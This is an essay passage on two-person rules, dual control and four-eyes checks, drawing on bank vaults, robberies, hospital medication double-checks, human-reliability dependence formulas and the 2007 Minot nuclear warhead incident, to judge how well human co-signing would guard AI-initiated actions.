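# Two-person rules and four-eyes controls as models for human sign-off on AI actions

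## What a two-person rule is and what it guards against

A two-person rule permits an act only when at least two authorised people take part in it or are present. Banks apply such rules to vaults, drug manufacturers to controlled ingredients, and the US military to nuclear weapons, where the rule is usually called the two-person concept. AI systems can now start similarly consequential acts, such as payments, code deployments and military actions. If a law or company policy required people to co-sign those acts, would the signatures protect against the same things as two-person rules do elsewhere?

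An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. An AI-initiated action is one that the agent chooses and starts, even if a person assigned the wider task. An action's co-signers are the people who must all approve it before it can take effect.

### Four forms

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, sorts these safeguards into engineered ones, such as a safe with two locks, and human ones, which work only as long as people follow a procedure. Sorting them by what the second person does is more useful for most purposes.

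Joint presence requires only that a second person be there. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* states that the aim is to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Casinos use joint presence in the count room, where a cashier counts the money while someone from an unrelated part of the organisation watches.

Dual control divides what is needed to act, such as keys or codes, between two parties so that neither can act alone. A bank safe-deposit box, for example, opens only with both the renter's key and the bank's key.

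In sequential approval, which banks call maker-checker, one person enters a transaction and another approves it. For example, an employee files an expense claim and a manager signs it before the firm pays. The two need not be in the same building or working at the same time, so this form is the cheapest to run and the easiest to build into software.

In independent re-verification, a second person repeats the work without relying on the first person's result, and somebody compares the two results. For example, two shop assistants might each count the day's takings. Pedersen describes a computing version by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), in which two administrators separately make the same change to copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the copies match. The researchers asked test users to plant a back door (a hidden way in). Each user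 built a different one in a different place, so no two matched and the system caught them all. This is a good result against saboteurs working alone, but Pedersen points out that two administrators who had agreed on their back door beforehand would have passed.

Sequential approval and re-verification are both four-eyes controls, a general term for requirements that a second person review or approve an act before it takes effect. Terminology is loose across industries. Financial firms speak of segregation of duties, and Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, uses "dual control" for any transaction that two people authorise together, whether or not each holds half of a key.

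### Four threats

Honest error is the most common reason to want a second person to check something, but dual control does almost nothing to prevent it, because two keyholders can open the wrong box together. Joint presence helps if the watcher understands the work, which is why the US Air Force requires both people in its two-person nuclear zones to be able to spot an incorrect act. A checker in a maker-checker system catches mistakes by comparing the maker's entry with the invoice or contract, but can do little more than judge whether the entry looks plausible if that is all they see. Re-verification is the form designed to catch errors, and it takes the most labour.

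Joint presence and dual control both guard against a rogue insider, someone who has real authority and means to misuse it, but joint presence can also add risk. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. Within days Canada's regulator ordered airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, and the US regulator tightened its own rule soon after. European pilots objected because the stand-in would often be a crew member who could not fly and whose background had not been checked as strictly as a pilot's. In a survey by the European regulator, many pilots said the rule added more risk than it removed, and by late 2016 the regulator was proposing to let each airline decide. The objection also applies in other settings, since joint presence gives more people access. It applies less to dual control,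 where the second person holds only half of what the act requires.

Maker-checker also stops a lone insider if nobody can fill both roles. Anderson describes a system administrator who creates two fictitious users and has them jointly authorise a large payment, so that one person gives both approvals.

An impostor with stolen credentials has no authority, only somebody else's password or card. Joint presence is a strong defence because the impostor has to appear in person, and a colleague will usually notice that it is the wrong person. Approval by computer is much weaker. Anderson describes a bank fraud that grew quickly in the 2010s, in which criminals take over the accounts of a couple of finance staff at a medium-sized firm. He observes that controlling two clerks' computers is simpler than corrupting two clerks, and may be little harder than controlling one if the firm sets up all its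 machines alike. An out-of-band check would help more than a third approver on the same network, because it confirms the request through a channel separate from the system making it.

Coercion differs from the other three in that the co-signer is honest, competent and correctly identified. Dual control gives some protection if the key holders are apart, because someone who threatens one of them gets only half the key. Anderson reports that the better-run banks present such controls to their staff as protection against blackmail and kidnapping. The reasoning is sound, because a manager who cannot open the vault alone is a poor target. Pedersen relays a security consultant's advice to credit unions that applies the same idea at opening time. One employee goes in and checks the branch while a colleague watches from outside. An intruder who seizes the first employee still cannot get the vault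 open, and the colleague is free to call the police.

### When both holders give way

Robbers can defeat a two-person rule by threatening both holders. On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the vault keys and each knew part of the combination, an arrangement that Pedersen calls a clear example of two-person control. Another guard, Tony Black, was working with the robbers and had told them which two men to look for. World History Encyclopedia's *The Brink's-Mat Robbery* recounts that the gang tied the pair up, poured petrol over them and threatened to burn them unless they opened the vault, which they did. The robbers could not open three locked safes inside, but they found about three tons of gold in boxes on the floor. Their haul was worth about £26 million.

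The split combination protected the vault only while an attacker could not reach both holders at once, and on that morning both were in the building. Distance did not help in Belfast in December 2004, when gangs went at night to the homes of two Northern Bank officials, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan, took their relatives hostage and sent the two men to work the next day. After closing time the officials let the robbers in, and the robbers took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part but offered no evidence at trial, and the court acquitted him. Pedersen reports that both men had keys to the vault, which is a little different from the vault needing both keys. The case is therefore weaker evidence about dual control, but good evidence that a well-staffed gang can coerce two people in different places on the same night.

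Vetting would not have closed the gap. Pedersen notes that the old banking documents list honesty, integrity and prudence as requirements for employees, but don't mention how vulnerable a person is to threats. The vetting he describes in modern industries still consists mainly of checks on criminal records, debts and mental health. An honest clerk with a family can pass all of these and still be easy to coerce. Controls that neither holder can override on demand offer more protection. A time-lock, for example, keeps a vault shut until a set hour even for someone with the right combination. A time-lock would have been little use in Belfast, though, because the robbers made the two men work an ordinary day first.

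### From clay seals to warheads

The two-person rule is much older than the Cold War missile crews to which people often trace it. Anderson describes how villagers in the ancient Middle East stored food in a communal warehouse in return for clay tokens, which the keeper sealed inside a clay envelope. When the farmer came to collect, the keeper broke the seal in front of a witness. Anderson suggests this may be the oldest known security protocol.

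The earliest two-lock safes in Pedersen's history carried £12,000 worth of gold by train from London to the coast in 1855, on its way to Paris. Each safe had two locks with different keys, and the South-Eastern Railway kept the keys at the two ends of the line so that nobody could open a safe on the way. Thieves still managed to, because a railway employee, William Tester, smuggled out one key for a professional criminal, Edward Agar, to copy, and the other was in an unlocked cupboard in the Folkestone office. Pedersen blames the administration around the locks, not the locks themselves. A railway employee later reported that staff typically fastened only one of the two locks. This looks like an early case of procedural drift, in which a quicker practice that nobody formally approved gradually replaces a written procedure.

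Banks came to the idea because they feared lawsuits. In 1878 Pennsylvania's supreme court found that a Pittsburgh safe-deposit company had failed to take ordinary care when somebody with a key emptied a customer's box. The vault stood open during business hours, so a visitor needed only the customer's key. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association gave its members advice that amounts to a two-person rule. It said that a company should never keep a key to a box it had rented out, and that staff should open and close the vault with two people present and put each box back in front of its renter. The committee complained that attendants often handled both keys themselves, sometimes with the customer out of sight, and blamed courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. By 1914 an Illinois company could describe its boxes to a court as opening only by the joint act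 of customer and company.

The documented history then has a gap of nearly fifty years. The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy on locking devices for weapons held by NATO forces. An attachment by the science adviser Jerome Wiesner lists what the devices should prevent, starting with action by "an individual psychotic". Pedersen's theory is that weapons custodians, casinos and airlines all borrowed from the banks. This is reasonable, but he has no document that shows it.

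### The computer-security version

Computer scientists openly borrowed the two-key idea. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published design principles for protecting information. One of these, separation of privilege, holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens with a single key. They credited Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that this applied to computers, and cited safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. They argued that once the mechanism is locked, the two keys can be kept apart and given to different people, organisations or programs, so that a single accident, deception or disloyal keyholder cannot expose the protected information.

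The keyholders in that argument may be programs, so the principle by itself gives no reason to require a human one. The guarantee also holds only if no single event can take both keys. The Brink's-Mat robbery was such an event, and so is malware that takes over two managers' accounts, which Anderson now counts among the dangers alongside collusion and impersonation.

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, published a formal model of separation of duty, the business counterpart of the two-person rule. In their model, certain records, such as account balances, can change only through approved procedures, each of which must leave the books in a valid state. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the records that user may run it on. Whoever draws up the list must ensure that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone.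 Only security officers may change the list, and the system records every change in a log that it can add to but not delete from. The system must also track unfinished transactions, such as a payment that one manager has approved and that still needs a second manager's approval.

Anderson finds two gaps in the model. It preserves balance without ensuring correctness, so it will not stop a teller from paying cash into the wrong customer's account. It also requires an "appropriate" separation of duty but includes no criteria for what is appropriate. In response, he distinguishes between two people authorising the same act and several people handling different parts of it. In corporate purchasing, a line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against both, and the accounts manager signs the cheque.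 Anderson thinks dividing the work this way, together with later audit, often matters more than shared authorisation, because it separates know-how as well as access.

He would keep joint authorisation for cases where a problem is detected late and is hard to recover from. His example is the letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another. A fraudster who obtains one has time to take the money, because the guaranteeing bank learns of the fraud only when the borrower defaults, so no single manager should be able to issue one. By contrast, a teller can easily take cash from the drawer, but the bank counts it every evening, which is usually enough to deter theft. By the same test, there is little reason to require a second person's approval for an AI-initiated payment that the bank can reverse the same afternoon, and a very strong reason to require it for a military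 strike.

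## How much protection a second person adds

A second checker helps most when the two people's failures are independent. The chance of an uncaught error is then the chance that the first person makes it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of a technician who forgets to put a standby diesel generator back online after one test in 100. An inspector misses the mistake one time in ten, so the generator is left offline after one test in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

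Swain and Guttmann, two psychologists, wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version came out in 1983. Its method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), is still widely used. They warn that simply multiplying two people's error rates is rarely valid. Dependence is the degree to which one person's failure makes the other's more likely, and they call a complete lack of it between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

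### From zero to complete dependence

Suppose a checker working alone would miss a share N of errors. The handbook gives five formulas for the share this checker misses once the first person has gone wrong. All five have the form d + (1 − d) × N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This can be read as the checker repeating the first person's mistake in a share d of cases and checking normally in the rest.

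The table applies the formulas to a clerk who gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, so 10,000 entries contain 10 errors. The last two columns show how many of those 10 get past a checker who would miss 10% of errors when working alone, and past one who would miss 1%.

| Dependence | Share missed after the first failure | Errors left, N = 10% | Errors left, N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1.0 | 0.1 |
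| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 10 | 10 |

When dependence is high, replacing the ordinary checker with one who is ten times better prevents less than half an additional error per 10,000 entries. Reducing dependence from high to low while keeping the ordinary checker prevents four. An organisation with a reasonably competent checker will therefore usually gain more by separating the two people's work than by finding a better checker.

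Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgement. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look implausibly rare. They also rejected an evenly spaced scale because it put low dependence a quarter of the way up, which they thought was much too far from zero. They settled on values that gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". They were thinking mainly of one person doing several tasks in a row, although they applied the same reasoning to one person checking another.

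Few people took up the invitation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades. They estimated d from the errors student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Across the eight pairs of actions they list, d ran from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level of 14%. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and the list includes only pairs with a joint failure. The students were also repeating their own mistakes rather than missing a colleague's. The formulas are a good guide to how dependence weakens a check, but a poor basis for promising any particular error rate.

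### What makes two people fail together

Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they belong to the same subsystem, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. They illustrate the levels with a man doing a tax return. If he adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way, dependence between the two attempts is high. If he adds from the bottom up the second time, dependence is low, though not zero, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If he waits a day, his arithmetic is more or less independent, but if he misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, he will probably misread it again for the same reason.

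A tax firm that works only from a client's records will catch arithmetic errors. It can't catch an expense that the client recorded wrongly but believably, because it has nothing to check the records against. Similarly, two managers who approve an AI agent's payment from the agent's own summary, without seeing the invoice, can't catch a believable error in that summary, however careful and independent of each other they are.

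Shared equipment has a similar effect. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three safety sensors with one set of test equipment, so a mistake in setting up that equipment throws off all three. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at 1 in 100, and judge that a technician who sees two sensors in a row needing adjustment will become suspicious nine times in ten. This leaves all three sensors wrong one time in 1,000. If the errors were independent, each with a chance of 1 in 100, all three would be wrong one time in a million.

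The second person's check is also less independent if they know the first person's answer or watched them work. In a 1993 standard, the US Department of Energy warns that someone who sees an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick the box will naturally assume that the operator got it right, even though the operator may have misread the label. It therefore favours a verifier who stays away during the operation and later walks through the procedure alone. When two people must be present together, the close watching that deters a saboteur can also lead the watcher to accept the operator's mistakes. A site guarding against both sabotage and error may need one person to watch and another to check afterwards.

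Trust can make a second person's check almost worthless. Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who tells an operator to restore a valve to its proper position. They estimate that if the operator forgets, there is a 90% chance the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done, because operators rarely forget and so supervisors seldom look. They advise analysts not to count the supervisor as a safeguard. Collusion is worse, because the two people have agreed to act together, which makes the second person's check completely dependent on the first person's actions.

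In 2021 the NRC published a newer dependency model for analyzing how the first person's failure changes the situation the next person faces. This analysis is more useful to a designer than deciding which of five levels applies, because it identifies what needs changing, such as the shared screen or the missing invoice.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them, and researchers can compare what the nurses gave with what the doctor ordered. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "five milligrams, yes?"

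Koyama and colleagues (*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, 2019) searched five databases and found only 13 studies with usable numbers. They rated three as good. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Koyama and colleagues concluded there is insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one.

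The individual results are more encouraging than that conclusion. In the good study with a positive result, observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. The good study without a significant result was a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues, who planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. With double-checking, 33% caught a wrong dose and 100% caught a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% with single-checking. But the trial was small, and the two groups handled different drugs, so nurses may have been warier of the drug that hospital policy singles out.

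The largest trial in the review, run by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. Taken at face value, these rates mean the second nurse let through about 71% of the first nurse's errors, which is worse than the 55% in the high-dependence example above. The comparison is rough because part of the count came from voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

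In a later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Observers recorded how each dose was checked, and a reviewer who did not know what they had recorded looked for errors in the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for all but 231. Of the completed checks, 3,296 were primed and only 36 were independent. Double-checking these doses was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with less serious ones.

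For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a second check, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may ask for a second check when they have a specific doubt, which leads the colleague to look properly, or the nurses who ask may be more careful in general. An observational study can't separate these explanations, but the result is at least some evidence that a second nurse can help.

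The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence works. In effect, the study tested the primed check that a two-signature rule produced in practice, and that check did badly. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) responded to the earlier review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It argued that the review mainly exposes a shortage of good studies and is no reason to stop using independent checks judiciously. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that the case for independent checks still rests mostly on the reasoning about dependence, with little direct measurement.

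Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units with no second check when preparing drugs were not significantly more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with those that double-checked every drug. It is hard to see why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none, and self-reported errors may reflect record-keeping more than safety.

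Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign, and as "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and often knew the drug and the patient well. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar causes, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and nobody free to be the second nurse. Even in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation built around finding hazards, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item they checked most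 often.

### When another signature reduces care

People tend to feel less responsible for a task when others share it, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can shift responsibility between the two nurses and make each less attentive, particularly when their roles are unclear. The first nurse relies on the second to catch any slip, while the second assumes that the first was careful.

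Adding a second checker could do little good, or even harm, if both checkers relax. Suppose a manager replaces one careful checker, who misses 10% of errors, with two relaxed checkers who each miss 30%. If they fail independently, 9% of errors get past both, which is barely better than the one careful checker. If their failures are moderately dependent, 12% get past both, which is worse.

The person who does the original work may also relax, and adding a second signature can then let more errors through, even if the new signer catches some. If the clerk who made 10 errors in 10,000 entries makes twice as many because a checker will review them, there are 20 errors, and a checker with high dependence misses 11, one more than the clerk would have made alone. These numbers are hypothetical, and the hospital studies do not measure how much either person relaxes.

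Dependence also reduces the share of remaining errors that a third signer catches. If each checker alone would miss 10%, a second independent checker cuts the clerk's surviving errors from 1 to 0.1. Under high dependence, the second checker cuts them only from 5.5 to 3.0. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because THERP assumes that each person's performance depends only on the person immediately before, which Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. For example, a third manager who sees two approvals already on the form has two reasons to assume that all is well.

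One remedy is to give each signer a different thing to verify, such as the payee's identity for one and the amount for the other. This makes it clear who is responsible for a missed error, but only one person checks each item, so the signers no longer back each other up. Another remedy is to hide each signer's decision until both have finished. Both signers then still check every item, and neither is influenced by the other's decision, but the same bad data can still mislead them both.

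### Wrongful refusals and delay

When everyone must approve an act, anyone can also block it. If each signer wrongly and independently stops a share r of sound acts, n signers together stop 1 − (1 − r)^n of them. Of the clerk's 10,000 entries, 9,990 are correct. If each checker wrongly queries 1% of these, one checker stops about 100, two stop about 199 and three stop about 297. Dependence between checkers helps here, because checkers who tend to query the same entries stop fewer correct ones in total.

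Even with a single checker, false alarms outnumber real catches. The checker who misses 10% and works independently catches nine errors while stopping 100 good entries, or about 11 false alarms for each real catch. Under high dependence, the ratio is about 22 to one. A checker who finds that nearly every query was unnecessary has a good reason to query less. The hospital studies measure errors and compliance but not how often a second nurse held back a correct dose, so they leave out part of the downside of double-checking.

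Westbrook and colleagues found that double-checking a dose took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, checking the 10,000 entries in the worked example would take about 1,070 hours. An independent checker would catch one error every 119 hours, and a checker with high dependence one every 237. Most office checks are much quicker than a bedside drug check, but the checker with high dependence would still need about twice as long per error caught. Checking also delays every action, including correct ones, and the delay can itself cause harm when a patient is in severe pain or a payment is due that afternoon.

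Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and giving wards the staff and time to do them independently. Requiring fewer checks without providing that support would save time but leave the remaining checks as weak as before.

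## Nuclear weapons custody: two people present and signed handovers

The US Air Force requires at least two qualified people to be present when anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each crew that takes over a weapon must first check what it is taking. On 29 and 30 August 2007, four groups in a row failed to make that check properly, and a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone on board knowing.

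### The two-person concept

The current rules are in the U.S. Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022). "Surety" is the military's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The rules centre on no-lone zones, areas around weapons and their critical components where nobody may be alone. Units mark these zones only at the inner entrances because a sign outside would reveal where the weapons are.

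A team consists of at least two people whom a commander has authorised. Each must hold a certificate of reliability, know the surety requirements of the task, be assigned to the task, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". If one member starts to do something wrong, the other must stop it at once and report it. These conditions largely meet European pilots' objection to the two-in-the-cockpit rule, which was that the second person might not understand the work. Members also take a surety course every 15 months and must score at least 80% in a closed-book test. A pass is imperfect evidence of competence, as a cheating scandal among launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base later showed.

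A violation of the two-person rule occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if the colleague could not have reached anything that matters. The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for somebody inside it. A specialist who is not qualified to be one of the two may enter only with a full two-person team as escort.

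Teams may depart from the two-person concept if a weapon system's safety rules allow it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. Even in an emergency, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

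The 2020 instruction replaced the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which had similar rules but a more ambitious aim. The older rules were meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act, while the current ones are meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for it. The newer wording is more realistic, because a colleague nearby may be too slow to prevent a quick act. The newer instruction allows one qualified person to watch a door alone during some maintenance at launch sites. Among other conditions, workers must first remove all critical components, and the entrance must have two combination locks that no single person can open. In effect, the Air Force accepts dual control there instead of joint presence.

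The certificate of reliability comes from the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, formerly the Personnel Reliability Program. Its purpose, according to a 2024 manual quoted by Inside Defense, is to "select and maintain reliable individuals" for nuclear duties. Before certifying a candidate, an official reviews their records, including medical ones. Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff must then report any change that could affect the person's reliability, and the official can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This continuing review makes it less likely that either member of a team is a saboteur or unfit for duty that day. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, since two healthy and loyal people can easily make the same one.

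### Launching a Minuteman missile

Minuteman III missiles are the land-based part of the US nuclear force. A crew of two officers in an underground launch control centre receives a launch order as a coded message and checks it against authenticators, which are sealed codes kept in a safe there. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The launch switches are placed so that one person cannot operate them all at once.

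U.S. Air Force safety rules require both officers to authenticate an order before sending a command to enable or launch a missile. No individual may have access to a combination of codes that could enable or launch a weapon, and the same ban covers the teams that carry and install the codes. One officer at a time may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if the authenticators are accessible, if a protective seal is in doubt, or if almost any visitor is in the room.

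Crews in other launch centres can also stop an unauthorised launch. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and block a launch command. A command from only one centre takes effect after a delay of at least 30 minutes, so if two officers agreed to launch without an order, other crews would have time to notice and block the command. The other crews' consent is not required, presumably so that a single surviving centre could still launch in a war.

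These rules govern how an order is carried out, not the decision to give it. A US president may order a nuclear launch without the agreement of any adviser, general or member of Congress. The launch crew checks whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise, so a genuine order based on a mistake would pass. Similarly, a person who confirms that a payment request came from the company's own AI agent has not yet judged whether the company should pay.

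### From Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the U.S. Air Force was retiring a type of nuclear cruise missile. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the warheads, and B-52s flew the inert missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber carried 12 missiles, six on a rack called a pylon under each wing. The flight on 30 August was to be the sixth of 12 such flights, according to a Department of Defense press digest.

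The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by a panel of outside advisers led by retired general Larry Welch, traces the error to a late change of plan. The movement plan originally named two pylons. Munitions staff at Minot swapped one for a pylon whose missiles had parts closer to expiry. They updated the movement plan but not the internal work documents crews used day to day, which still listed the original pair. One of that pair still had its warheads because nobody had prepared it for the flight.

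On the morning of 29 August, a breakout crew, which opens the storage building and releases weapons from it, went in with the outdated list. The crew had to first verify the status of every weapon in the building, including each missile's payload. They did not do this properly and failed to notice that the missiles on one of the listed pylons still contained nuclear warheads.

Three more groups were then required to verify the payload: the convoy crew before hooking the pylon's trailer to the tow vehicle, the crew chief before accepting the load at the aircraft, and the aircrew before accepting the missiles for flight. None followed the procedure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) reports that the aircrew inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the inert missiles.

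At least one person, a deputy maintenance chief at Minot, saw that the pylon's number did not match that of the one due to fly, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that February. He did not tell his supervisor or ask anyone to verify the payload. The munitions scheduling office also gave permission to move the pylon without verifying its status. The officer who led the first investigation agreed that about 25 people had failed in some duty.

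An official U.S. Air Force timeline shows how long the mistake went unnoticed. Crews finished loading the bomber at 5:12 p.m. on 29 August, and it took off at 8:40 the next morning. It stood at Minot for more than 15 hours with six nuclear warheads aboard and, an Air Force general told the senators, without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. It landed at Barksdale at 11:23 a.m. and waited there for most of the day.

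Crews finished unloading the pylons at 8:37 p.m. The Barksdale convoy crew followed the correct procedure, and by 8:50 p.m. staff had identified the warheads and set up security. About 36 hours had passed since the pylons left storage.

The warheads were never armed, and Air Force witnesses stressed that they had stayed in the Air Force's possession throughout. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, replied that pilots who do not know they are carrying nuclear weapons cannot take proper care of them. The Air Force put the chance of a plutonium release at very small but not zero if the plane had crashed or the crew had needed to drop the missiles.

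### Four checks, one assumption

The four checks at Minot were far from independent. The ferry flights were for moving inert missiles, so everyone who handled the pylon had the same reason to think that it was harmless and that looking inside was a formality. The last three checks therefore added almost nothing to the first.

The Defense Science Board acknowledged that this belief might explain the lapse, but did not accept it as an excuse. The same checklist applied whatever a missile was thought to contain, because missiles with live, test and training payloads look alike from outside. A payload check is most useful when everyone is already sure what the missile contains, because nobody would otherwise discover a mistake.

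The Barksdale crew had no better information, and they too had good reason to expect inert missiles. They found the nuclear warheads because they looked at the missiles themselves. Designers can rarely give every checker different expectations, but they can require each one to examine the object and record what they found.

No-lone zones and extra guards apply only where people know that a nuclear weapon is present, so the mistake that put the warheads on the bomber also removed the guards around it. A rule that people must co-sign high-consequence AI actions would have the same weakness if the AI system itself decided which actions were high-consequence, because any action it wrongly classed as routine would reach no co-signer. The bomber case is not evidence that joint presence fails against a rogue insider, since nobody acted alone or meant any harm.

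### How the procedures drifted

Shared belief explains why four groups were careless on the same occasion. The Defense Science Board found that carelessness had become normal because procedures in the bomber units had drifted for years without adequate review by anyone above the bases' commanders.

Verifying every weapon in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work going on. To save time, crews had begun doing other work alongside it. On 29 August they were already connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle before the verification was finished. Doing both jobs at once takes attention away from the check and makes it more awkward to stop, because the crew is already preparing to move the pylon before anyone has established what is on it.

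Pylons with inert missiles were also supposed to carry a readily visible sign. Crews had once put placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but at Minot they had come to use a single 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper placed somewhere on each pylon. The panel found no written directive describing what the marking should look like.

The most important loss was the signed handover. When a weapon passed from the breakout crew to the convoy crew, and then to the crew chief and the aircrew, the people involved used to physically check its serial numbers and sign a formal document. The Air Force had dropped this procedure for bomber weapons but kept it for land-based missile warheads. The stated reason was that missile warheads regularly leave the base for distant launch sites, while bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises. That reasoning applied poorly to the ferry flights,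 which took missiles from a nuclear weapons store to another state.

Requiring a signature alone might not have been enough to catch the error, because the breakout crew took a pylon that was on their list, and its numbers would have matched. To find the mistake, a signer would have needed to compare the numbers with the revised movement plan or with the build-up sheet, which records the missiles and warheads on each pylon. The deputy maintenance chief noticed a mismatch of this kind. A signed handover would still have made one named person answerable at each step.

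The wording of procedures had loosened along with practice. Checklists required the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the people the panel interviewed did not think this meant a physical check, so they could honestly tick the box after reading a document. A later study by the same panel, the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), found that in the early 1990s the Air Force had replaced its regulations with instructions that tended to state what people should achieve but not how. The panel thought this approach unsuitable for nuclear weapons, where small differences in interpretation can have serious consequences.

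A change in how the crews saw their job lay behind all this. Since the end of the Cold War, bombers had spent most of their time on conventional missions, and B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically estimated that nuclear work made up 5% to 20% of their job. Most of those handling bomber nuclear weapons had never served on nuclear alert. They took weapons out, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back, and came to treat the work as an exercise. One experienced aircraft commander told the panel, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

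Air Force witnesses at the Senate hearing put more emphasis on a breakdown of discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. Senator John Warner said this was hard to reconcile with the evidence of long decline. The evidence for long decline is stronger, because crews who had no part in the flight were also confused about what the procedures required, and the panel still found confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks later. Disciplining individuals may have been justified, but it could not have corrected a misunderstanding that their replacements shared.

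### Why inspectors missed it

The Air Force inspected its nuclear units every 18 months, and the inspections covered the steps that failed: taking weapons out of storage, moving them to the aircraft, loading them, and handing them to the aircrew. Yet the Defense Science Board found that no inspection had led anyone to question the loss of signed handovers. The board said this loss created possible single points of failure, which nuclear planners had long considered unacceptable.

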